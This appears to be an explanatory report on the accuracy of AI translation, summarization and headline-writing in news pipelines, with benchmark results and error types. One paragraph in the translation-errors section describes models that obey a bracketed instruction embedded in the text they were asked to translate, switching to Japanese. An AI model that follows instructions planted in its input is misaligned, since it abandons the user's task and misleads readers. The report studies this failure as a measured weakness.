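# How accurately AI translates, summarizes and fact-checks the news

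## What an automated news pipeline is and who runs one

A news pipeline is the series of steps that carries a report from its source to a reader. In an automated pipeline, software does some or all of those steps. It may transcribe a recorded interview, translate an article, summarize it in three bullet points, write its headline, use it to answer a reader's question, or check one of its claims against other evidence. *AI Transcription and Translation in Journalism* (2025), a review of 55 studies and articles by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), reports that newsrooms have used some form of automation for more than fifty years and that Google has offered machine translation since 2006. Large language models are newer. They are trained on large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. A single model can do nearly all of these jobs, and publishers, search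 engines and phone makers now use such models on the news every day.

### One report on its way abroad

Suppose a radio reporter in Porto interviews a hospital director, who says in Portuguese that the hospital will not close its maternity ward before March. Transcription software turns the recording into text, but CNTI notes that such software sometimes adds words nobody said, more often where the speaker leaves long pauses. The reporter writes the article from the transcript, and software may then suggest a headline and a short summary to go above it.

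Ten public broadcasters in nine European countries share stories through A European Perspective, an exchange with automatic transcription and translation. The trade-press guide *I am a public service journalist* follows one story through it. A Portuguese editor approves the story for sharing, and another member requests a translation or uses an existing one. Someone at the original publisher reviews the translation, and the partner usually does another quick check before publishing. At the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the journalist Fiona Hearst picks which of the exchange's stories appear on its website each day.

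Other readers may get the same story in a translation that nobody has checked. YEP News, a public website that grew out of the exchange, automatically translates items into English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. If a journalist has verified a translation in the exchange, the site uses that version. Otherwise, readers get the machine translation, with a button for reporting mistakes. The exchange collects nearly 3,000 stories a day, according to the French news agency AFP, which has joined YEP News. Checking even a fraction of them by hand in five languages would take a large staff.

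More steps follow once the story has left the publishers' sites. A search engine may translate the headline for someone who searched in Hindi. A phone may shorten the news alert to half a line. A chatbot, a conversational AI product such as ChatGPT or Gemini, may answer the question "Is the maternity ward in Porto closing?" with the article as one of its sources. A fact-checker's software may pick out the director's claim and look for evidence on it. The steps have no fixed order, and each can work on the output of another, so a chatbot can summarize a translation of a summary. A step's source text is whatever goes into it, whether that is the original report or the output of an earlier step.

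### Publishers that process their own reporting

Le Monde uses AI to translate articles for its English edition, whose editor-in-chief, Elvire Camus, described the process in The Connexion's *How Le Monde in English finally broke even with AI and subscriptions*. A version of ChatGPT designed for Le Monde's content writes the first draft. In the early years, DeepL, a dedicated translation system, did this. Professional translators then correct the draft, which the trade calls post-editing, and bilingual editors proofread the result. A team of ten in Paris and Los Angeles has translated about half of Le Monde's articles this way. The paper's managers had considered an English edition in the 2010s but decided it would cost too much. With machine drafts, the edition broke even a year ahead of its five-year plan. Most of these articles would probably never have been translated from scratch by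 people, which matters when comparing the machine drafts with careful human translation.

The financial daily Les Echos works in a similar way. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude produce the drafts, and English-speaking journalists proofread them. Le Figaro has no English team and hands the work to Worldcrunch, a Paris media company.

The BBC World Service launched a Polish website, BBC News Polska, as a twelve-month pilot. Tobitt, in *Inside the pilot BBC World Service website using AI translation*, reports that four native Polish speakers run it. They use software from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the association of public broadcasters, that combines the translation tool DeepL with OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper. A journalist approves every article, and the site labels those that AI has translated. The team may also add Polish figures, a Polish expert or a different picture,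 so some of these articles deliberately differ from the English versions.

At Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, the main tool is plain X, which transcribes, translates, subtitles and produces voice-overs. People can correct its output at every stage, according to van der Kreeft, Lorenz and Amaral (2024), in *plain X*, though this doesn't mean they have to. DW Innovation's *plain X*, a page from the broadcaster's development team, describes the latest machine translation as "almost perfect" but still treats a human in the loop as crucial.

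Reuters is a news agency that sells its text to other newsrooms, so an error there can travel further. According to company figures in Ramachandran's *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*, AI now generates bullet-point summaries for 94% of major stories, whereas 33% had such summaries before the tool existed. More than 100 translators in seven languages use CheckMATE, a tool that improves machine translations. Journalists edit and verify the output. Another tool, Fact Genie, extracts news from company press releases and drafts headlines and opening paragraphs. Reuters editor-in-chief Alessandra Galloni told a London conference that a person looks at everything before it goes out, and that the tools are good at routine but have "real trouble prioritising". Tobitt (2026), in *News agency bosses at Reuters and PA explain differing ‘red line’*, reports that Jack Lefley, editor of the British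 agency PA Media, said no when asked at the same event whether PA would let AI skim a set of press releases and write a summary. PA uses AI for transcription and for searching archives and data, but never to generate content for its newswire.

Broadcasters also summarize for their own readers. Norway's NRK puts a few AI-written bullet points under many headlines, with a note that its journalists have reviewed them (Reuters Institute, *How Norway’s public broadcaster uses AI-generated summaries to reach younger audiences*). The BBC began a public trial of "at a glance" summaries in June 2025. Its journalists generate them with a single approved prompt, according to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025).

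In February 2026, Nikkei Asia, the English-language title of the Japanese publisher Nikkei, gave paying subscribers automatic translations of headlines and articles into Korean, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Hindi, Malay and Tagalog (Nikkei Asia, 2026). Under its *Automatically generated content policy*, the English originals go through the usual editorial review but the translations do not, and the company doesn't guarantee that the translations are accurate or complete. Publishers seem more interested in such features than their audiences are. CNTI cites a 2025 finding that 65% of publishers were exploring AI translation, while 24% of audiences were interested in it.

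Most of these descriptions come from the organizations themselves, and they are better evidence of the rules than of what reviewers actually do. A reviewer may compare every sentence with the original or only skim the English version. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (2026) draws on 20 media managers' accounts of how they are changing their workflows. Its summary describes human oversight as "increasingly under pressure".

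### Journalists working from foreign sources

Reporters can also run a foreign document or interview through a translation tool and use the output to write a new article. France Médias Monde, the parent company of France 24 and the radio station RFI, allows automatic translation of texts and interviews for documentation. Its *AI Best Practices* (2025) requires a person to validate the output and makes the journalist responsible for first establishing that the documents are reliable. The Associated Press revised its rules along similar lines in July 2026. Its journalists may use AI for translation, transcription and document summaries, but a journalist must review all output, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026).

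These pipelines are attractive partly because they can handle many languages. *Live Page Translation*, an older BBC News Labs project, translated foreign news pages for BBC staff. Its developers gave the example of a journalist on the Hausa service who might have to monitor news in Arabic, Turkish, Somali and Swahili. In Ghana and Nigeria, Dubawa transcribes radio broadcasts in several local languages and checks them for false claims. Its developers trained it specifically on local dialects and accents, CNTI reports.

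If the reporter misses an error at this stage, it becomes part of the original report, and later translations and summaries can repeat it even if they are faithful to that report.

### Platforms and aggregators that process other people's reporting

When a search turns up little in the searcher's language, Google may translate the title and snippet (the line or two beneath the title) of pages in other languages, including news. It translates into languages including Arabic, Bengali, French, Hindi, Indonesian and Korean. AI Overviews, the summaries Google has placed above search results since 2024, can also lead to translation. When they lack enough material in the searcher's language, Google translates English pages and serves them from its own web address, according to Slator's *Google Automatic AI Translations Search*, so the visit stays with Google.

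Headlines have caused more anger. CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) reports that Google Discover, a personalized feed in Google's smartphone app, made AI-written headlines a regular feature in January 2026. Google says these are titles for "trending topics", but they look like headlines and often link to a single story. Google also tested rewritten headlines in ordinary search results, which it told CJR was a small experiment with no planned rollout. Publishers have no say in the wording, even though their names may appear next to it.

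YEP News is an aggregator too, but its suppliers have joined it, and their journalists can replace a machine translation with a checked one.

### Readers with a browser, a phone or a chatbot

Readers can run the last step themselves. According to Google's *Open translated pages on Search*, tapping a translated search result opens the page in Google Translate, which also translates any links the reader follows from there.

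Owners of Apple devices can choose to have long or stacked notifications summarized, according to Apple. Apple withdrew the feature for news apps in January 2025 after complaints from the BBC and others, and restored it with iOS 26 later that year. 9to5Mac reports that each summarized news alert now carries a footer naming Apple's AI, and that anyone who turns the feature on for news sees a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information."

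A reader can ask a chatbot for any article at any length, in any language the model handles. Broadcasters have begun to build their own chatbots. The EBU's *Making media multilingual* (2026) presents NEO, a conversational system for news content, as a current project. In all these cases the system produces its output on request, and no editor reads it first.

### Fidelity, and why it is not truth

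Fidelity is how closely the text a reader gets matches the meaning of the original report, with nothing important added, lost or altered. Google Discover has made each of these errors.

Addition means putting in something that the source text does not support, and is usually called hallucination when a model does it. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* describes an example. The technology site Ars Technica told readers not to expect the Steam Machine, a gaming computer, to be priced like a console, but Discover's headline was "Steam Machine price revealed".

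A headline can also mislead by omission. Another article reported that one AMD graphics card had outsold Nvidia's entire current series at a popular German retailer. Discover shortened this to "AMD GPU tops Nvidia". Because the headline didn't mention sales or the retailer, a reader could easily take it for a claim about speed.

Alteration means changing the original content. For example, Discover promoted a PCMag article with the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban", but CJR notes that the article reported the opposite.

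The word "important" matters in the definition because a summary has to omit things. Nobody is misled if the one from Porto drops the hospital director's first name, but if it drops the "not", an expectant mother may book a bed elsewhere. An error that changes what a reader would believe or do is called a critical error, and a plain accuracy percentage doesn't distinguish it from a harmless omission. CNTI found no research on what level of accuracy is good enough for journalism, and warns that a tool with 95% accuracy can still miss crucial nuances. The BBC's Polish adaptations are also hard to score, because a strict comparison with the English would count a Polish expert as an addition even though an editor included the expert deliberately.

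Fidelity to a source is different from truth. If the hospital director lied, a faithful translation repeats the lie. If the reporter got the month wrong and a chatbot gives the right one from another source, the chatbot's answer is true but unfaithful to the report. Fidelity is the standard for translations, summaries and headlines. A fact-check aims at truth, but it also needs fidelity, because a checker with a bad translation will test a claim that nobody made.

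### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually from among the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. For a source text x and an output of n tokens y₁ … yₙ, the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

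P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers to give a slightly higher probability to the token that actually came next. Further training on examples and ratings gets it to follow instructions such as "translate this article". Dedicated translation systems like DeepL also predict the translated words from the original ones.

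In the Porto case, x contains the Portuguese sentence, including its "não". After "The hospital will", the token "not" should be by far the most probable. But suppose the model gives too much weight to "close", perhaps because its training text contained many examples of hospitals closing wards, and the program picks that token. The program could then produce the perfectly grammatical sentence "The hospital will close its maternity ward before March." The basic procedure has no separate step that compares the finished sentence with the original.

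CNTI calls such tools "epistemologically indifferent" to truth, since they choose words by probability and have no way to determine what is true. This describes the mechanism fairly but can make the results seem worse than they are. Most output is right because the most probable translation is very often also the faithful one. Developers can also have a model compare the draft with its source text, which catches some errors, though this check relies on prediction too. Older translation programs often wrote clumsy sentences, which warned readers that something might be wrong. A missing or added "not" in the sentence about the maternity ward gives no such warning, because the sentence reads equally well either way.

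## How machine translation changes a news story

Readers of a translated story usually can't see where it departs from the original. Researchers study translation errors by having people, and increasingly models, compare the two texts passage by passage. Current systems translate most sentences correctly, but a few kinds of error recur, and some can reverse a story's meaning.

### From source text to translation

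To translate an online article, software first separates the text from the web page's formatting, then translates it whole or in pieces. Older systems translated one sentence at a time, so they couldn't use earlier sentences to identify "she" in "She denied it." Language models can process a whole news story at once, but this doesn't help when a search engine translates only a headline and the line beneath it.

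The model turns each token of the source text into a long list of numbers. It recalculates these lists many times, each time mixing in information from the other tokens, so "brace" gets different numbers next to "crash" than next to "teeth". The model uses these lists to write the translation. Each new word also depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can spread. If the translation calls a surgeon "he" in the first paragraph, "he" becomes more likely in the fifth.

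*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Cohere trained a language model to translate. The developers began with examples of instructions and good answers, including human translations, and then relied on material produced by other models. In one important step, their model wrote a draft, a second model marked the errors and a third corrected them. The marking and correcting stopped when no major error remained or after ten rounds. Training then made the corrected version more probable and the draft less so. In a later step, another model graded the translations, and training rewarded high grades.

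This works well. Even after the first stage, the model translated more than 90% of the training documents without a major error, so the developers had to search for harder ones. But another model classified what counted as an error, and training does little to remove the kinds of mistakes that model doesn't detect.

### Errors that matter in the news

Many words have several senses, and a translation system can pick the wrong one. One English headline used the phrase "brace position", the posture passengers take before a crash. The French translation was "position de force", a position of strength, which suggests someone with the upper hand rather than someone about to take a blow. The system may have made this error because "brace" can also mean "strengthen" and "position de force" is a stock phrase in French reporting on politics and negotiations. A wording with "se préparer au choc" (to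 prepare for the impact) would have kept the meaning.

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), who created the Last Translation Benchmark, give a less dramatic example. Someone says a horse was "travelling beautifully" that day. One machine translation into Czech uses the verb for going on a journey, whereas the human translator wrote that the horse galloped.

Among small errors, dropping a "not" does the most damage, as with the maternity ward in Porto. Sometimes it is unclear what the negation applies to. The benchmark includes a famous Latin oracle, "Ibis redibis nunquam in bello morieris", in which "nunquam" (never) can go with the verb before it or the one after, so the soldier will either never return or never die in the war. Most models translated it into German with the soldier coming home safely. Politicians also make ambiguous statements, and a translation that picks one meaning reports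 something they didn't say.

A translation system can easily drop a hedge too, turning "The company may cut 400 jobs" into "The company will cut 400 jobs." It can also make a claim stronger by adding to it. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) compared the Chinese company's new translation model with its predecessor, Hy-MT2. One test text was an English advertisement for a food supplement "designed to support" strength. Hy-MT2's Chinese translation added claims that the ingredients were outstandingly effective and combined perfectly.

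Machine translation can mistranslate names that are also ordinary words. Hy-MT2 translated a Chinese headline about a person named Xia Yuyu as saying that "the summer rains" had touched countless Chinese people. The characters in the name can mean something like that. The same translation described 1.4 billion people as "moved to tears", although the original said only that they were moved.

Some place names also imply a political position. Japan administers the Senkaku Islands, which China claims and calls the Diaoyu Islands. A system trained on Chinese text could easily use the Chinese name when translating a Japanese report into Chinese, because Chinese writers use that name. For a Japanese broadcaster, this would be a political error, even though the name refers to the right islands.

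Machine translation may keep a number's digits but change the quantity. Chinese counts large numbers in units of a hundred million, so 14 of these units must become 1.4 billion in English. A German "Billion" is an English trillion. Leaving out a unit of measurement can also mislead readers. In an American forecast, 30 degrees is just below freezing, but if the translation omits "Fahrenheit", a French reader will expect a hot day.

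Gender is a problem whenever the target language has to specify it and the source language leaves it out or expresses it elsewhere. Zouhar and colleagues give the example "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the Czech word "sestry", which makes the nurses women. Readers can infer that they are men from "men's world record" at the end of the sentence. Often a news story contains no such evidence. An English report about "the judge" may never mention the judge's gender, but a French translation will usually have to specify it.

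Translating a form of address can make unrelated people seem like family. In a Korean dialogue from the benchmark, an apple seller politely calls an elderly customer "grandmother". Most models translated this as "Grandma" in English, so the customer appears to be haggling with her grandchild.

Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. One of Tencent's examples is an English headline about a university hockey team winning a rough exhibition game. Hy-MT2 translated it into Chinese as a narrow victory, leaving out "rough" and "exhibition". A reader would probably think the game was a competitive match.

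Quotations need more care than the surrounding text because readers expect them to be the speaker's own words. Suppose a French minister says "Nous demandons une enquête". "Demander" means "to ask", but it looks like "demand", and the English translation says "We demand an inquiry". A Polish newsroom working from the English will then print "żądamy" (we demand). The Polish matches the English, but the minister sounds much angrier than in the original French. The safest remedy is to go back to the French, if someone on the staff can read it.

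Machine translation of a recording can also miss the speaker's tone. In one of the benchmark's audio clips, a German speaker sarcastically congratulates someone on a job done badly. Two of the models, Voxtral Small and Gemini 2.5 Flash, translated this as sincere praise. A newspaper that quoted either translation would report the opposite of what the speaker meant.

Language models have also introduced a new kind of error: they can follow text that looks like an instruction instead of translating it. Zouhar and colleagues asked for a French translation of a sentence with a bracketed note saying the target language should be Japanese. Most of the language models switched to Japanese, while Google Translate translated the note into French. An article that quotes instructions to a chatbot could cause the same error.

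### How researchers score a translation

The most detailed common method is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. An annotator who knows both languages marks each error in the text and records its type, such as mistranslation or omission, and its severity. Each severity has a weight. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, use the following weights:

Penalty = 1 × minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors

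Other projects choose different weights. To compare texts of different lengths, one can divide the penalty by the number of words and turn the result into a score out of 100:

Score = 100 × (1 − penalty ÷ words)

One translation of the 600-word Porto story might read smoothly, with three small slips, but wrongly say that the ward will close before March. Another might be clumsy, with twenty awkward phrases but no error of substance.

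| Translation | Minor | Major | Critical | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, but without the "not" | 3 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 97.8 |
| Clumsy, but accurate | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 96.7 |

The translation that sends an expectant mother to another hospital gets the better score. If the penalty for a critical error were 25 points, the order would change, but the false story would still score 95.3, which looks excellent. A longer article with the same error would score even higher, because the penalty would be spread over more words. No choice of weights really solves this, because under the formula enough good sentences can make up for a false one. A newsroom that cares about such errors has to count them separately.

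Large evaluations now mostly use a quicker method, error-span annotation (ESA). Annotators highlight each error, grade it as minor or major, and then score the passage from 0 to 100. A document's score is the average of its passages' scores. Suppose the Porto story has twelve paragraphs. If an annotator gives 95 to eleven of them and 20 to the one with the missing "not", the story scores 88.8.

ESA has no grade above "major", so a reversed headline can get the same grade as a much less harmful mistake. In the largest evaluation of 2026, human judges marked 561,481 errors, about half of them major. Kanojia and colleagues note that none of these errors is labeled by type, so there is no way to tell from the data how many were lost negations.

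Averaging scores over passages can also miss problems that run through a whole article. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten professional English-to-Korean translators. The translators scored some documents translated by a single system and others stitched together from different systems' passages, so that names, terms and levels of politeness could change within a document. Across 18,420 judgments, the single-system documents averaged 86.1 and the stitched ones 86.9. But when the researchers showed people matching extracts and asked which read like one translator's work, they chose the single-system extract 87% of the time. People can see the inconsistency, but the scoring method gives them nowhere to record it. If a translated news story gives one official two different titles, a reader might think they are two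 people.

### How far annotators disagree about errors

Scores like these depend heavily on who marks the errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared the marks of highly skilled professional translators with those from the annual evaluation by WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. The professionals marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators found, but WMT's annotators marked only 21% of the errors that the professionals found. Two automatic detectors caught 33% to 44% of the professionals' errors. Some of the professionals' additional marks may reflect taste, since professional translators can be strict about style, but the gap is large enough that a low error count may partly reflect a quick reading.

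Tencent asked ten annotators who had majored in English to score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English on a 100-point scale. For a typical translation, the standard deviation of the ten scores was about 16 points. It was 3 points when the company's automatic judge, which runs on two language models, scored each translation ten times. Consistent scores can still be wrong. Tencent also checked how often each rater and a panel of experts preferred the same translation in a pair. The automatic judge agreed with the panel on 60% of pairs and the average annotator on 55%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Both rates are low, though many of the pairs may have been nearly equal in quality.

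Automatic detectors can also flag far too many errors. On data from the 2025 evaluation, Kanojia and colleagues found that xCOMET, a widely used detector, marked 6.8 errors per paragraph, while human annotators marked 0.7. It also tended to label errors as major or critical when people considered them minor. The more errors people marked in a paragraph, the lower they tended to score it (a correlation of −0.69). The correlation for xCOMET's count was only −0.14, so paragraphs with many xCOMET marks were hardly more likely to be bad.

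For these reasons, a single error rate for machine translation doesn't mean much unless readers know which person or software marked the errors. Comparisons in which the same people judge all the translations are more useful, because a strict annotator is then equally strict with all of them.

### Machines and human translators at WMT

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the best-known comparison of this kind. Its general task used to be called the news translation task, and news is still one of the domains (WMT, 2026). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 round, which compared 60 systems. The organizers chose harder texts than before. People evaluated the translations for half of the 30 language pairs, using Error Span Annotation (ESA) for most of them and Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)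 for two.

Kanojia and colleagues later selected the translation that the annotators had rated highest for each of 1,409 paragraphs from seven of those pairs. These translations averaged 94 out of 100, ranging from 83 for English into Icelandic to 99 for English into simplified Chinese. A typical paragraph therefore had at least one nearly flawless translation, by a person or a machine, but no single system produced one every time.

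The 2026 round, WMT26, better reflects the current state of machine translation. Its human evaluation was contrastive, with annotators seeing several translations of the same passage together. Kanojia and colleagues, who took part in the contest, recalculated the results from the released judgments for sixteen language pairs and 44 systems, including human translators.

Human translation from scratch came first. Post-editing came eighth, below six of the competing systems, when every passage counted equally, but second when every document counted equally. Each spoken item, such as the transcript of a video, was a document with only one passage, so the second method gives much more weight to speech, where machines did worst. The ranking is a rough guide, because human versions existed for only six of the sixteen language pairs and the annotators didn't judge every system on the same passages.

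Comparisons on identical passages are fairer. Kanojia and colleagues' own entry was a composite in which seven models produced up to 26 translations of each document and software selected one. On 1,363 passages that a person had also translated from scratch, the human version averaged 83.7 and the composite 78.0. Much of the gap came from speech. On 437 news passages that also had a human post-edited version, the composite scored 0.3 points higher, far too small a difference to matter.

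For written news, a machine translation could on average match a post-edited one, as judged by these annotators. Half of the composite's news passages scored 90 or more, but 7.7% scored below 50. The news documents had about twelve passages each, so that is nearly one bad passage per story on average, though the bad passages may cluster in certain stories or languages. The best systems should do better, because the composite lost most of its points where the software had selected a translation from one of the smaller, openly available models. Where it had selected one from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was about level with the strongest entries.

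Translation errors are a greater concern for broadcasters, because 30% of the composite's spoken passages scored below 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest systems, averaged 89 on text-only documents and 75 on those with video or screenshots. The transcripts came from speech recognition and contained errors, but the annotators judged the translations against the original video.

Le Monde and several other publishers use post-editing. In WMT26, post-edited passages had fewer marked errors than translations from scratch (0.81 per passage against 1.22) but slightly more major ones (0.36 against 0.30). A good draft may save the editor from small slips but also make a serious mistake easier to miss. However, the difference in major errors is small, and the two sets of passages may not have been equally difficult, so this is only weak evidence that post-editing leaves more major errors.

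Some of the strongest entries no longer rely on one pass through a model. One of them, Wayfinder, combines several translations and then checks the result, according to Machine Translate's conference programme, *WMT26*. Such methods take more computing time, and a publisher that translates thousands of stories a day may not want to pay for it.

### The Last Translation Benchmark

Test sentences that have become easy no longer show where strong systems fail, so Zouhar and colleagues collected sentences that those systems translate incorrectly. The first version of their Last Translation Benchmark, with contributions up to September 1, 2026, has 3,456 inputs in 109 languages. Most are texts of about 20 words, and some are images, audio or video.

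To add an example, a contributor submits an input and a correct translation and sees how up to ten systems translate the input. The contributor writes one or more verification rules that describe exactly what a translation must get right. For the sentence about the nurses, the rule excludes "sestra" and similar words that imply women. A language model checks every translation against the rules. The example qualifies only if the human translation passes and all but two of the ten systems fail. A second person who knows both languages then reviews the example and rejects it if an expert translator could not have translated it correctly from the same input.

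The rules make checking easier than translating. A model that overlooks the men's record when it translates will probably overlook it again when asked for a general opinion of the translation, but it can easily check whether a particular Czech word is there.

Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 models on a selection of 911 text examples, chosen partly for their difficulty. A translation passed if it satisfied all the rules for its example. With the open model Gemma 4 as the checker, the pass rates included these:

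| Translator | Examples passed |
|---|---|
| Human contributors | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4% |
| Google Translate | 2.9% |

Other checkers gave somewhat different figures (Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranged from 37% to 44%) but ranked the models in much the same order. The table doesn't include newer models such as Gemini 4 Argon.

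The benchmark collects failures on purpose and, as Zouhar and colleagues say, gives no everyday error rate, so the 97% figure doesn't mean that Google Translate gets 97% of all sentences wrong. Contributors kept trying until they found something that most systems couldn't translate, which took ten attempts on average. Many examples are puns, slang or riddles that a news agency would never send out. The human score is also high by design, because the same person wrote the translation and the rules. When 22 other bilingual annotators scored a sample, they gave the human translations 81 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77. After reading the rules, they changed the scores to 91 and 68. Without the rules, apparently, even people who know both languages don't notice some of the errors, or don't mind them.

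General-purpose automatic judges did worse. When Gemma 4 graded the translations without the rules, it gave GPT-5.6 Sol's translations 87 and the human translators' 78. On material like this, automatic grading can give a higher score to the version with the error.

One experiment gave the translating models the human-written rules before they started, and their average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. When the models had to write their own rules first, it reached only 13%. Part of the jump came from a few human rules that nearly give away the answer. Even so, the models could evidently write most of the correct sentences once the rules showed them where the trap was. An editor who knows that a story depends on one ambiguous word can therefore help a great deal by mentioning it in the instructions.

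Tencent's test set is closer to ordinary use, with 5,000 real-world texts from ten fields, including politics, finance and sport. The automatic judge found at least one mistranslation in 31.8% of Hy-MT3's translations, down from 56.0% for its predecessor, Hy-MT2. It found an omission or addition in 5.5%, down from 21.2%. About 41% of Hy-MT3's translations got a perfect score and 2% scored below 60. Its average of 91.3 was close to those of GPT-6.1 Sol (92.5), Claude Opus 5.5 (92.1) and Gemini 4 Argon (90.3).

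These percentages are rough. Tencent built the model, the test set and the judge. One of the judge's two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also took first place as a translator. Zouhar and colleagues found that most models they tried as general judges ranked their own translations too high. "Mistranslation" also covers everything from a slightly wrong shade of meaning to a reversed headline, so the share of stories that would mislead a reader is probably much smaller than 31.8%.

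## Languages with little training text

The systems in these comparisons learned to translate from enormous amounts of text, which most of the world's languages don't have. According to CNTI, English accounts for about half of online content, and no other language accounts for more than 6%. Languages with little text available for training models are called low-resource languages, though some have tens or even hundreds of millions of speakers.

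### Why quality falls

A model learns how to use a word from the sentences that contain it. German training text might contain the word for "ceasefire" tens of thousands of times, near words for negotiating, declaring and breaking one. If another language's training text contains its word for "ceasefire" three times, the model has few examples to learn from and may pick a vaguer word or a wrong one. This is less of a problem for common words, but news depends on rare ones, such as the names of offices, diseases and legal charges.

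Translation systems also learn from parallel text, the same sentence in two languages. Developers use software to collect these pairs from the web, and the *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) explains why this works badly for small languages. Suppose a program examines a million candidate pairs, and only 500 are real translations. If it finds all 500 but wrongly accepts 0.2% of the others, it adds about 2,000 false pairs, and four fifths of the collection is wrong. If half a million of the candidates were real translations, as might happen with a larger language, the same error rate would hardly matter.

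Software that identifies a page's language also makes more mistakes with small languages. *Quality at a Glance* (2021) describes a manual audit of 205 language-specific collections of web text, at least 15 of which contained no usable text. Even people who barely knew the languages could easily spot the problems, which suggests that nobody had checked the collections.

### Scores on the same test

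Kocmi and colleagues ran their own model and its competitors on the WMT26 texts. GPT-5.6 Sol rated accuracy and fluency, and the score is the average of the two ratings, out of 100. The version of North Small Translate shown here also marks and corrects errors in its own draft.

| System | German | Estonian | Icelandic | Irish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | 89.7 | 73.5 | 67.2 | 69.6 |
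| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.1 | 62.5 | 55.7 | 50.7 |
| Command A Translate (2025) | 83.4 | 51.1 | 42.1 | 38.4 |

A model that scores well in German may score poorly in languages with less training text. Google's Gemma 4 31B gets 89.6 in German, almost equal to Cohere's North Small Translate, but only 41.3 in Icelandic. The gap between languages is closing quickly, though. Cohere's model from the year before, Command A Translate, scored 45 points lower in Irish than in German, while North Small Translate scores 20 points lower.

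Kocmi and colleagues found that one training step made their model worse in a few low-resource languages, which they blame on the judging model's poor performance in those languages. The automatic scores for Icelandic and Irish are therefore less certain than the score for German. Icelandic also came last among the best-rated WMT25 translations when human annotators scored them.

### Translating through English

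Few web pages exist in both Indonesian and Tagalog, but many exist in English and one of those languages. A system can therefore translate Indonesian into English and then the English into Tagalog, using English as a "pivot". Newsrooms do much the same when they translate an English agency report of an Indonesian speech.

English lacks some distinctions that Indonesian and Tagalog both make. Each has two words for "we", one that includes the listener and one that doesn't. When an Indonesian minister says that "kami", the "we" that excludes the listener, must cut spending, the minister means the government. In English this becomes "we must cut spending", and a Tagalog translation of the English may use "tayo", which includes readers among those who must cut back. Each translation is correct for the sentence it was made from.

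Translating through English can also introduce an ambiguity. French uses "libre" for a press free from control and "gratuit" for a newspaper that costs nothing, and Swahili makes the same distinction with "huru" and "bure". English uses "free" for both, so once "une presse libre" has become "a free press", the Swahili translation can wrongly use "bure". Mistakes in the English translation also carry over into the final one, as with the French minister's "demand".

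Language models may also rely on the grammar of a pivot language. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) gave models samples of disguised languages and asked about their grammar, sometimes adding translations into a pivot language. When the pivot was Japanese, which puts the verb last, Gemma 4 wrongly attributed that word order to 74% of the languages that don't have it, compared with 15% when it had no pivot. The test didn't measure errors in translated news, but it shows how strongly a pivot can distort a model's reading of an unfamiliar language.

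Translating through a pivot language can still be better than translating directly. In *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026), going through Italian improved translations from Piedmontese, a regional language of northwestern Italy, by up to 2.15 points on a measure of overlap with a human translation. Italian is closely related to Piedmontese, but English is rarely that close to the languages it connects. Developers are also reducing the need for pivots by training models on direct translations between non-English languages, which made up a significant part of the training material for North Small Translate.

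### Good and bad results in African newsrooms

For *AI in African Newsrooms*, Gondwe surveyed 19 news organizations in Tanzania and interviewed 38 journalists about how they use AI to translate and transcribe international news. The translations were highly accurate but often lost cultural nuance. According to CNTI, about 13% of the translated sentences had a mistranslation, a minor ambiguity or a missed cultural detail. "Street food", for example, became "food of the road" in Swahili. At that rate, a 20-sentence story would contain two or three flawed sentences, though many would be as harmless as this example.

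Gondwe also found that relying on respected international sources made journalists more susceptible to misinformation. When stories conflicted, the journalists could not reliably determine which was right using either translation or fact-checking tools.

Other journalists are less satisfied. Editors in southern Africa complained that AI tools mispronounced indigenous names and handled local nuance poorly, according to Stuff (2026). The 30 Zimbabwean journalists interviewed for *Newswork in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence* were using AI tools but regretted how little these support African languages.

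These findings conflict less than they seem to, because AI translates some African languages much better than others. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026), people rated translations from English into two West African languages, giving Hausa between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5 and Fongbe between 1.0 and 2.2. Some of the models were old, including GPT-4o, so today's scores may be higher. Swahili seems closer to Hausa. Experts who rated machine-translated medical material for *HealMed* (2026) gave Swahili the lowest marks of eight languages, but the average across the eight was above 4.7 out of 5.

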